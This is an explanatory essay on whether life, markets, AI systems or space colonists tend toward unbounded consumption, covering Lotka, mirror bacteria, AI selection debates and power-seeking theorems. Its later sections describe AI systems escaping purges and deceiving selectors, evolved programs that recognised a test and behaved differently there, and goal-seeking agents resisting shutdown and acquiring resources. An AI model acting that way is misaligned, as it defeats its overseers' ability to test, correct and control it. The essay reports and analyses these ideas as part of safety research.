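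The same is true of matter. Even if organisms have already taken up all the usable matter, they can circulate it faster. Lotka's example was American farming, which then fed about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, the same fields could feed twice as many people without holding more plants at any given moment. Lotka compared this circulation to a wheel that life can enlarge or make "spin faster". Natural selection, the process by which variants that spread faster become a larger share of the population, would preserve variants that did either.

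Lotka concluded that selection tends to maximize the flow of energy through life "so far as compatible with the constraints", though he admitted that he had yet to establish what that phrase meant. He cautioned that evolution doesn't necessarily maximize anything, because selection can only work on the variants that turn up, but he thought suitable variants would probably appear sooner or later. He also noted that the most economical user has the advantage where energy is limited.

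The physicist Luís Bettencourt is more confident, writing in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics requires every organism to obtain energy, but it doesn't guarantee that the one that obtains the most will leave the most descendants. A plant that grows more leaves catches more light but also loses more water and feeds more caterpillars. The clause about constraints is also a problem, because anyone can call whatever energy flow life happens to have the largest possible under the circumstances. Lotka's argument is best read as a claim about direction. If usable energy is going unused and a variant can reach it for a net gain, that variant is likely to spread.

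### Oxygen

The clearest case dates from about 2.4 billion years ago. Photosynthesis needs electrons, and early photosynthesizers got them from substances such as hydrogen sulfide or dissolved iron, which are plentiful only in certain places. Cyanobacteria used water instead, so they could live almost anywhere with light, water and a few minerals.

Cyanobacteria give off oxygen when they split water. Once there was too much oxygen for iron, volcanic gases and other chemicals to absorb, it built up in an atmosphere that had held almost none, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive, and it may have chilled the planet by destroying methane, a greenhouse gas. The cyanobacteria did not intend any of this, so the episode supports the claim that a consumer can do great harm without malice.

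It is weaker as a precedent for gray goo. The change took millions of years, and cyanobacteria did the harm by releasing oxygen as waste, not by eating other organisms. They also didn't displace all other life. Other organisms came to use the oxygen, because an organism gets about 15 times as much usable energy from sugar by burning it with oxygen as by fermenting it. Cyanobacteria are still abundant, and in much of the ocean they are still short of iron.

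### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 young reindeer on St Matthew, an uninhabited island of 332 square kilometers in the Bering Sea. The island had plenty of lichen, and its only native land mammals were a vole and the arctic fox. The herd grew to about 1,350 by 1957 and 6,000 by the summer of 1963. *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1968) reports that fewer than 50 survived the following winter. When the biologist David Klein returned in 1966, he found 42. Only one was male, and it probably could not breed, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*. The herd later died out.

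Klein concluded that food, "through interaction with climatic factors", controlled the herd, although people often describe the crash as animals eating until nothing was left. Miller, Barry and Calvert re-examined his data in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005) and blamed the winter.

Klein had reported a fall from 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, which looked like an early sign of hunger. Miller and colleagues traced the 75 to a small sample that Klein had earlier rejected as biased. The ratio for the whole 1957 herd was also 60, so there was no fall. Body weights did drop, but only to the level of mainland reindeer. Miller and colleagues argue that a tightening food supply would have thinned the herd over several years, but it lost 99% in a single winter. In other herds, deep snow or ice has caused such crashes by blocking access to food that was still there.

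The growth figures don't settle the matter. The herd grew by 34% a year up to 1957 and by 28% a year from then to 1963. Growth probably slowed partly because the first herd had 24 females and only five males, which favored fast growth early on. If the island's carrying capacity had been near 6,000, growth would have fallen almost to zero by 1963 under the logistic equation. So either the island could feed many more reindeer, or the herd was using up a stock of slow-growing lichen. Miller and colleagues accept that heavy grazing had affected the herd's prospects or soon would have. The counts show that a herd with food and no predators kept multiplying for 19 years, and that nothing in the animals' behavior slowed it down in time.

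### What life leaves alone

Most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth does not go into living things. Freitas puts photosynthesis at about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 0.08% of that sunlight.

That comparison understates how much sunlight plants use. The figure equals 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, about the energy in the finished sugar, so it measures the energy plants store and leaves out most of the light they absorb. Even in theory, most plants can turn only about 10% of the light they absorb into biomass, according to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. Air and clouds also stop about half of the sunlight before it reaches the surface. Life must therefore absorb at least a percent or so of the light at the surface, and probably several. The rest falls on desert, ice, rock, nutrient-poor water, or leaves that already have more light than they can use.

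Lotka's principle still holds, because those are constraints. But it means that "spare" resources are mostly ones that no local organism can use. The energy has been there for billions of years, and life still has not evolved a way to capture most of it.

The word "unbounded" also fits a lineage much better than an organism. A lineage has no built-in maximum population and would grow without limit if conditions allowed, though none has done so for long. Individual organisms stop all the time. A lion that has eaten sleeps for most of the day, and a bear stores fat and then hibernates. *E. coli* divides when it has food and shuts down much of its activity when it doesn't, and nothing in the cell represents a larger population as a goal. Animals have hunger and sexual desire because those traits helped their ancestors leave descendants, but having these drives is different from wanting as many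 descendants as possible.

Humans show the difference best. In 1998 they used about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts, according to Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, about twelve times what their bodies ran on. Most of it came from coal, oil and gas, which other organisms had barely used, so this fits Lotka's principle. But people in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, and in more than half of the world's countries women now have too few to replace the population. Humans have more to spare than any other species, and they use much of it for heating, travel and goods instead of reproduction. Consuming and copying are the same activity for gray goo, but people have separated the two, and their consumption has still kept rising.

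### Does life prove that goo is possible?

Some defenders of the gray goo scenario answer every engineering objection by pointing to life. They argue that living cells are self-copying microscopic machines that have already covered the planet, so the scenario is possible.

Discover's *Biology and Self-Repair* points out that life has already solved the problem of microscopic machinery that can repair itself. Living things also get their own raw materials and run on sunlight or on other organisms, outdoors and in water, so physics does not rule those abilities out. But in the gray goo scenario, one kind of replicator turns everything else into itself, and no kind of organism has ever come close to doing that. Life took billions of years to cover the Earth, and it did so as millions of kinds that compete with and eat one another.

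A skeptic can also use this to argue against runaway growth. Existing organisms descend from a very long line of successful competitors, so a new replicator with no ability that they lack would have no advantage over existing microbes and would probably compete poorly with them.

The reply is that evolution works in small steps, and organisms have to survive each one, so it can miss designs that would do very well once complete. For example, almost all organisms use the same genetic code to translate genes into proteins, and viruses depend on their hosts using it. An organism with a thoroughly different code would be immune to the viruses that attack its relatives. Evolution can hardly produce such a code gradually, because changing the meaning of one code word alters thousands of proteins at once. An engineer could avoid this problem by rewriting the whole genome to match the new code.

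That reply is sound, but it supports the possibility of green goo. It shows only that some organism could beat its present rivals. The winner would still need sunlight or food, water, and whatever nutrient is scarcest. It could not live everywhere, and it would digest some materials, such as wood, only slowly. Viruses and predators would start adapting to it. Such an organism could wreck ecosystems over years or decades without turning the biosphere into copies of itself.

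*Green goo is plausible*, an essay written in reply to doubts about gray goo, predicts much faster results. It calls evolution "dumb and slow", cites invasive species such as the vine kudzu, and suggests that an AI could design organisms able to take over the biosphere within months, weeks or even days. Much of its case rests on natural growth rates. For instance, corn grows from a quarter-gram seed to a quarter-kilogram cob in about 80 days, doubling in mass about every eight days.

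By the same arithmetic, one corn seed would outweigh the Earth in about two years. This hasn't happened in some 9,000 years of farming, because the eight-day doubling time applies to a plant with a cleared field, water and fertilizer, and there isn't another equally good field for every seed at the end of the season. Kudzu, nicknamed "the vine that ate the South", hasn't taken over the South either. Minimum doubling times give the growth rate, r, in Verhulst's equation, but the dispute is about K, the population the environment can support.

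There may be little room to improve r either. According to SciTechDaily, Tsvi Tlusty and Albert Libchaber argue from basic physics that a self-reproducing machine in salty water needs to be about a micron across and to take about 1,000 seconds to copy itself. If they are right, bacteria are already close to the limit, and a designed cell would have to outcompete them by dying less often.

### Mirror bacteria

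Biologists have identified one hypothetical organism that might do exactly that, a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to flip together, but scientists might one day build one.

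In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned against trying. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that the bacteria would be immune to natural bacteriophages and hard for many predators to digest. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might also fail to respond, because they recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Most of the group had at first doubted the danger, but they came to recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe.

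Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness. Cooper and Sweere think that nitrogen, phosphorus and sulfur would pose no problem and that usable carbon would be the limiting resource. They expect the carbon shortage to slow the bacteria but not starve them.

A population grows when births exceed deaths, so even a slow-growing one can expand if few of its members die. Suppose that an ordinary bacterial population grows by 30% a day but stays level because it loses 30% a day to viruses, predators and other causes. If its mirror version grew by only 15% a day but lost just 5%, it would double about every week. These figures are invented, and nobody has the real ones. Cooper and Sweere say that the outcome in each place depends on whether growth on the limited food supply can outpace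 deaths from causes that chirality doesn't affect, such as drying out and competition from other microbes. They also note that molecules of the wrong handedness might poison mirror bacteria in the wild, though the limited research so far has found toxicity only at concentrations higher than those in nature.

Adaptation would probably favor mirror bacteria over their natural predators and viruses. Mirror bacteria would have unfamiliar food all around them from the first day, so any mutant able to eat it would benefit immediately. Predators would gain little from evolving the ability to digest mirror bacteria until these were already common, and natural viruses would be very unlikely ever to evolve the ability to infect them. Some existing antibiotics should still work on patients, but Cooper and Sweere see almost no way to remove mirror bacteria from an ecosystem once they are established.

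Cooper was one of the 38 scientists, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which campaigns on the issue, so their update is not an independent check. The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory is trying to build a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) places mirror life "on the distant horizon". Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body and could make good drugs, and Zhu compares halting the research now to banning alternating current before electrification, according to *Mirror Life*, a summary of the debate.

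The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Adamala and colleagues want new limits only on steps such as assembling a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, not on most work with mirror molecules. Zhu's objection is mainly about timing and cost, which is no reason to think that a mirror bacterium would be harmless. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be building one and that experts say the necessary advances are 10 to 30 years away. But it also reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life is growing.

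Even in the worst case, mirror bacteria would differ from gray goo because they could cause a catastrophe while consuming only a small share of the biosphere. Most living matter would be poor food for them, at least at first, so they would not turn forests into more mirror bacteria. They would do harm by multiplying inside bodies that failed to clear them and by displacing the microbes that ecosystems rely on.

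### Appetite as a value

Effective accelerationism, a movement that formed online in 2022, welcomes life's tendency to consume energy. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, hold that thermodynamics favors systems that capture and use more energy. They think people should help this process by speeding up the development of technology, especially AI.

Lotka's argument supports that view less than it seems to. It concerns selection where usable energy is left unused, and he argued that selection favors economical use where energy is scarce. It is also not a law that living things use up as much energy as possible. *What did Lotka really say?*, a critical reassessment, argues that his principle is equivalent to modern principles about entropy production only under stringent extra conditions.

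Even if life did always tend to use more energy, it would not follow that using more is good. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in 1740 that facts about what happens can't establish what ought to happen unless some value is also assumed. If the tendency is inevitable, nobody needs to help it along. If people can resist it, they need a reason not to, and the tendency itself can't be that reason, just as the tendency of measles to spread is no reason to let it spread.

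If energy use were what mattered, a gray goo swarm that replaced the biosphere and captured ten times as much sunlight would be an improvement. A swarm that wasted most of its energy would also be better than an efficient one that built the same machines. Few accelerationists would welcome either conclusion. They can answer that energy matters because it supports intelligence and civilization, which is a serious position. But then the value lies in intelligence and civilization, and whether more energy use serves them depends on who uses the energy and for what.

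## How selection favors faster consumers

When heavier consumers leave more descendants, as in Lotka's principle, a population can consume more and more even if none of its members changes its habits. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and the differences must affect how fast each kind spreads. These conditions don't require genes or purposes, so they can apply to machines and companies as well as organisms.

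### A two-point advantage

Suppose that 99% of a population belongs to a type that grows by 10% a year, and 1% to a type that grows by 12%. After t years, the ratio of fast to slow is

F/S = (1/99) × (1.12/1.10)^t

If a fast type starts as 1% of a population and grows at 12% a year while the rest grows at 10%, the ratio of fast to slow rises by only about 1.8% a year. After a century the fast type still makes up less than 6% of the population. It reaches half after ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10) years, which is about 255, and 99% after another 255. By then the average growth rate has risen from about 10% to almost 12%, though no individual has sped up.

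| Case | Time for the fast type to reach half |
|---|---|
| 10% and 12% a year | 255 years |
| 10% and 20% a year | 53 years |
| 10% and 50% a year | 15 years |
| 10% and 12% a month | 21 years |
| 10% and 12% a week | 5 years |
| 10% and 12% a year, fast type starts at one in a million | 767 years |

A larger difference or a shorter generation cuts the time drastically. Rarity matters much less. Starting 10,000 times rarer only triples the wait.

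The calculation doesn't depend on unlimited growth. No real population could grow by 10% a year for 255 years, because it would end up 36 billion times as large. But if crowding removes the same fraction of both types each year, the ratio of fast to slow still rises by 1.8% a year. Once the total stops growing, the slow type's numbers fall, and it can die out without the fast type attacking it.

Selection favors heavy consumption only where it produces more copies. If fast growth is a disadvantage when resources are short, selection may instead favor the type that consumes less.

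### AI systems as a population

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems differ in their design and goals, developers make new ones by modifying or imitating old ones, and companies adopt those that perform best.

Competition can make AI systems greedier even if nobody selects for greed. Hendrycks imagines some companies forbidding their AI agents to break the law while others require only that theirs avoid getting caught. An agent with the looser rule has every option the stricter one has and a few more, so it tends to earn more, and rival companies copy it. Similarly, operators will readily delete a system that is easy to remove and keep one that their business can't run without. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of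 others, as a liver fluke's traits do.

He expects the process to be fast because the number of generations matters more than the number of years. A human generation takes decades, whereas a program could copy and modify itself in minutes.

Hendrycks doesn't expect selection to produce Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. A system with a senseless obsession would do badly against rivals without one, and hoarding power can also make an agent less fit. Selection therefore works against unbounded consumption that doesn't help the system spread.

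Hendrycks concludes that natural selection among AI systems is assured and that only its intensity is in question. But Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own examples of things that evolve include languages, car designs and musical genres, most of which threaten nobody. He answers that AI systems differ because they can act, compete with people and eventually do without them. He may be right, but then the danger depends on those abilities and on which traits help a system spread, and meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't establish either.

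An essay by Jamie Freestone on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that self-perpetuation has to come before any other goal, since whatever fails to persist disappears. Freestone admits that this is a tautology. It also doesn't follow that a thing must preserve itself to persist. Wheat, for example, has lasted for thousands of years because farmers plant it.

### Firms that serve one another

Companies compete, imitate one another and go bankrupt, so selection can act on them too. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared them to the paperclip maximizer in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already pursue market share just as single-mindedly. He thought their executives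 imagined superintelligence as ruthless capitalism because that was the behavior they knew.

Chiang wanted readers to worry about companies more than about AI, but his comparison also supports the selection argument. A company can behave like a maximizer even if nobody in it wants unlimited growth, because less aggressive companies lose customers or get bought. Unlike Bostrom's machine, though, companies are limited by their need for workers and customers, by the courts, and by owners who want to take money out.

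The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how automation could remove some of those brakes. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one, companies hand their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another. A mine might sell ore to a steelmaker, which supplies a robot factory, which equips the mine. Critch calls this a production web. It no longer needs people as workers or customers, and it gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Reforming one company doesn't help, because another takes its place.

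In the production web, output builds the capacity for more output, a loop that was missing from the paperclip story. But the companies still have owners. A company whose AI managers acted in its shareholders' interests could automate completely, trade in the same web and be just as efficient, then pay its profits to people who would spend them on food and land.

The two-type example shows how strongly competition would work against this. Suppose two groups of companies both earn 12% a year on their capital. One pays two points of that to its owners, who spend it, and so grows by 10%. The other reinvests everything and grows by 12%. If the paying companies start with 99% of all capital, they will still have half of it after 255 years. Competition therefore favors the reinvesting companies only weakly, and only if their owners go without income from them for centuries. The paying companies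 also keep growing, so their owners get richer every year. Those owners are worse off only if the two groups compete for something that doesn't grow, such as land.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish the same two outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

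Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets serve people because people have money, and most people have money because others need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere. A company that insists on close human oversight is slower than its rivals and loses business to them. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

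Taxes and welfare payments could keep money flowing to people, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that rich companies would use their influence to weaken such policies. Their account also depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress were interrupted, companies would still need workers, and that need would remain one of the strongest limits on them.

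### Breeding or wild evolution?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people killed or did not breed from the dogs that bit them. Selfishness is common among wild animals because each animal's survival depends largely on its own efforts. Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for selection in the wild.

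So far, AI development has been closer to breeding than to natural selection. People decided what to build and release, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did not produce its successor by copying itself and competing with other models. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for deadliness.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he argues that competition determines much of what human selectors choose. If a company selects for caution and therefore loses to one that selects for performance, its good intentions won't affect which systems spread. This reply is fair where caution reduces sales, but it fails where customers or regulators demand caution.

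Boudry and Friederich also argue that inheritance between AI systems is loose. Natural evolution mostly builds complex traits through many small changes passed from parents to offspring. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once, so there may be no continuous line of descent in which a drive for dominance could build up. Hendrycks's argument requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. Borrowing can even help a simple trait spread faster. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, and a profitable shortcut could spread through the AI industry in the same way.

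The dispute resumed in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI that can evolve. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think even breeding could go wrong. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they point out that farmers selected for traits that did not make animals harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping.

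They also warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If ten of a million copies of a program can hide from a purge that deletes 99.9% of the rest, one purge leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and the ten hidden ones. A second purge leaves about one ordinary copy and the same ten. Bacteria regrow from the survivors, but a developer can reload a tested version from a file, so the hidden copies matter only if they can multiply by themselves.

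*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases of something like this happening in software. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves with random errors, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy when given the test's inputs.

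Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI would hide selfish aims from the people selecting it only if it already had them, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. Ofria's programs had no aims and still got past the test, but they copied themselves over many generations, which commercial models do not do.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that developers can judge a complex system only by its behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behavior for thousands of years. He adds that a model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its success doesn't affect its future spread. This last claim goes too far, because flattery does spread if users prefer a model that flatters them and its developer trains the next one on their ratings. But this process favors models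 that please customers, which is quite different from favoring models that take resources.

The two sides in this exchange largely agree about what would be dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, in software as well as in biology, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But neither side has measured how strongly the market selects for AI systems that consume more.

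To tell when a system is approaching that point, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that an auditor check whether it can copy itself, whether its memory or code persists and can change, whether anything rewards some variants over others, and whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. They cite Continual Harness, a setup in which an AI agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory as it runs. This meets the conditions for persistence and change, but a single agent revising itself is not yet a population of competing variants. Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

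### Changing what spreads

Laws can reverse selection without stopping competition. In the two-type example, any tax or penalty that cuts the fast type's growth by more than two percentage points makes it the slower one. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer while companies and countries competed. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped push the airline into bankruptcy.

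AI may be a harder case than flying. Airline passengers die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose safe airlines. But the buyer of an AI system may profit while other people bear the harm, as with a factory that pollutes a river. Customers then put little pressure on companies to make AI safe, so most of that pressure has to come from the law. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, which makes rules harder to write. A tax in one country can also send business to another.

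If the faster type's growth rate is two percentage points higher per year, lawmakers have generations to respond. If it is two points higher per week, the faster type will make up half the total in less than five years, and it will look unimportant for most of that time.

### A race between the stars

Coordination would be hardest among colonists spreading through space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled settlers who use each star system's resources to launch ships to the next. If the leading ships travel at close to the speed of light, no message or police force sent from behind can catch them for a very long time. Settlers who stay to build or save fall behind. The frontier therefore fills with descendants of those who moved on quickly, even if almost everyone at the start preferred a slower life.

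In Hanson's model, colonists at the frontier leave some resources unused, because extracting the last of a system's resources takes time and those who do it fall behind. He predicted large quiet regions with vast unused resources. Selection can therefore favor speed at the expense of thoroughness, whereas gray goo is supposed to both spread fastest and consume most thoroughly.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that if other civilizations existed in the galaxy, their machines should have reached us already. A civilization would need to build only one self-copying probe, which would travel to a nearby star, make copies from local material and send them onward. Tipler estimated that such probes could explore the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years, a small part of its roughly 10-billion-year history. Since none are here, he concluded that no other intelligent beings exist in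 the galaxy.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that probes multiplying without limit would eventually consume the galaxy, so any sensible civilization would refuse to build them and would stop others from doing so. They also thought people had searched far too little to conclude anything from finding no probes.

Their first point has to hold for every civilization, because one exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. A careful builder could instead limit each probe to a few copies. But if a copying error removed the limit from one probe, its copies would outnumber the others. Good error checking could make such faults extremely rare, so the risk depends on engineering as well as selection.

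The second point is still somewhat persuasive. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) argues that probes are a rational way to explore and that some may have visited. Traces of asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes, so Ellery suggests searching the Moon for unusual isotopes left by nuclear reactors. Probes could therefore have visited, taken a little material and moved on, but gray goo would have consumed the Moon and the asteroids.

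Astronomers can look for waste heat farther away. A civilization that surrounded a star with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, would give off the star's energy as infrared light. Ellery reports that searches using two infrared satellites found no Dyson spheres, and that nobody has observed a galaxy full of them. Dust around stars can look similar, so individual cases are hard to judge, but nothing has visibly taken over a nearby galaxy.

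### What an empty sky rules out

Hanson returned to the question in 2021 with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. Their model describes "grabby" aliens, civilizations that expand steadily, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. It can explain why we see no aliens even if such civilizations are already common in the universe.

Suppose an alien civilization starts a billion light-years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years, and its ships arrive about 110 million years later. We could see it for only the last tenth of the time between its start and its arrival. At half the speed of light, we could see it for half that time. Nobody would evolve in a region the aliens had already taken, so anyone looking for them must be somewhere they have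 not reached. If the expansion were fast, most such observers would see no sign of it.

Hanson and colleagues estimated that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. These figures depend heavily on their assumption that humanity appeared surprisingly early and that this needs explaining. They also used the empty sky to estimate how fast these civilizations expand, so it can't also count as evidence for their model.

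The absence of any visible unbounded consumers in space is evidence against ones that started early and nearby, and against slow ones that we would have had plenty of time to see. It is little evidence against fast ones that started far away or have yet to start. It also doesn't show that such a consumer is impossible, since nobody within view may ever have been able to build one.

Ellery mentions an idea, proposed by some writers, that civilizations are silent because their own AI destroys them. Runaway AI is a poor explanation for the silence, because an AI that destroyed its makers and kept expanding would be as visible as an expanding civilization. The explanation works only if the AI stops expanding or dies with its makers.

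## Why a goal-seeking system would want more resources, and when it would stop

Selection can explain a drive for more resources only in things that multiply and compete. A single AI with no rivals or descendants might still consume a great deal if resources helped it reach its goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, resources would nearly always help, because systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same means.

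### From goals to resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It rests on a distinction between final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals.

Suppose an AI is an optimizer whose final goal is unknown. The goal might be curing a disease or calculating the digits of pi. The AI is unlikely to reach it if somebody switches the AI off or changes its goal. It can usually do more with extra energy, materials and computing hardware, and with better technology and a better mind. So it has a reason to stay on, keep its goal, and seek these resources and improvements, even if it values none of them for their own sake. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would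 probably do so. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason, he wrote, "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources".

Bostrom's other premise is the orthogonality thesis, that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, people can't count on a very intelligent AI to recognize that computing more digits of pi doesn't justify using up a planet.

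Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online introduction, illustrates the idea with a traveler who finds huge metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveler can tell that somebody built them for a purpose without knowing what it was, because so many projects need the same kind of equipment.

The weak step in the argument is from resources being useful to a system being likely to pursue them. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help most people with their goals, yet few people try to get it, because trying takes years and usually fails. For some goals, acquiring resources gets in the way. An AI told to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to build a power station. How often the drawbacks outweigh the benefits depends on the goal, but the argument is supposed to work whatever the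 goal is. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out what would be true of most goals.

### A theorem about power

The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The agent in the paper moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward function lists the reward for each state and represents the agent's goal.

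Here is a smaller tree than the ones in the paper. The agent can switch itself off, which is final, or enter a room. From the room, it can go on to state A or state B and stay there. Suppose the three possible endings are worth 3, 2 and 1, and only the ending matters. There are six ways to assign those values:

| Off | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
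| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is best in four of the six cases because the room leads to two endings and the off switch leads to only one. This is true even if the agent doesn't fear being switched off or value being in the room.

In the theorem, "most reward functions" refers to a count over every possible way of reshuffling a reward function's values among the states. Turner and colleagues proved that if one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many reshufflings favor the first choice as favor the second, whatever the original reward function. The count gives every reshuffling equal weight, regardless of how likely a developer is to build that goal into an AI.

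"Power" means the ability to do well under many different goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward there, and V(s) is the best total reward the agent can collect from s onward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. The average is taken over a range of reward functions. If the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. The room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. A room with n exits would have a power of n/(n + 1), so each additional exit adds less.

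The proofs assume that the agent can see exactly which state it is in and always acts optimally. They also assume that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, which is rare in a messy world. A second theorem covers more environments, but only for agents that maximize their average reward over the very long run. In Pac-Man, for example, getting caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

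Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They did not prove this, although it is the claim that matters most for the comparison with goo.

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that an agent act optimally in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their results cover any way of choosing that depends only on the outcomes' expected utility, meaning the average of their values weighted by probability. This includes an agent that picks at random among endings that are good enough. In the small tree, if any ending with a value of 2 or more is good enough, such an agent still switches itself off in only a third of cases on average.

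### What the count leaves out

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such counts can predict behavior. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Similarly, if the off switch in the small tree had ten settings that differed only in the color of a light, ten of the twelve endings would be off, so switching off would be best in ten cases out of twelve.

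If that result is a good prediction, developers can make an AI willing to shut down by adding colored lights. If it isn't, because any sensible agent would value all ten settings alike, then the original count wasn't a good prediction either, since the count depends on how finely someone has divided up the possibilities.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of how many ways those values could be reshuffled. For example, he would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reshufflings that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they say it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

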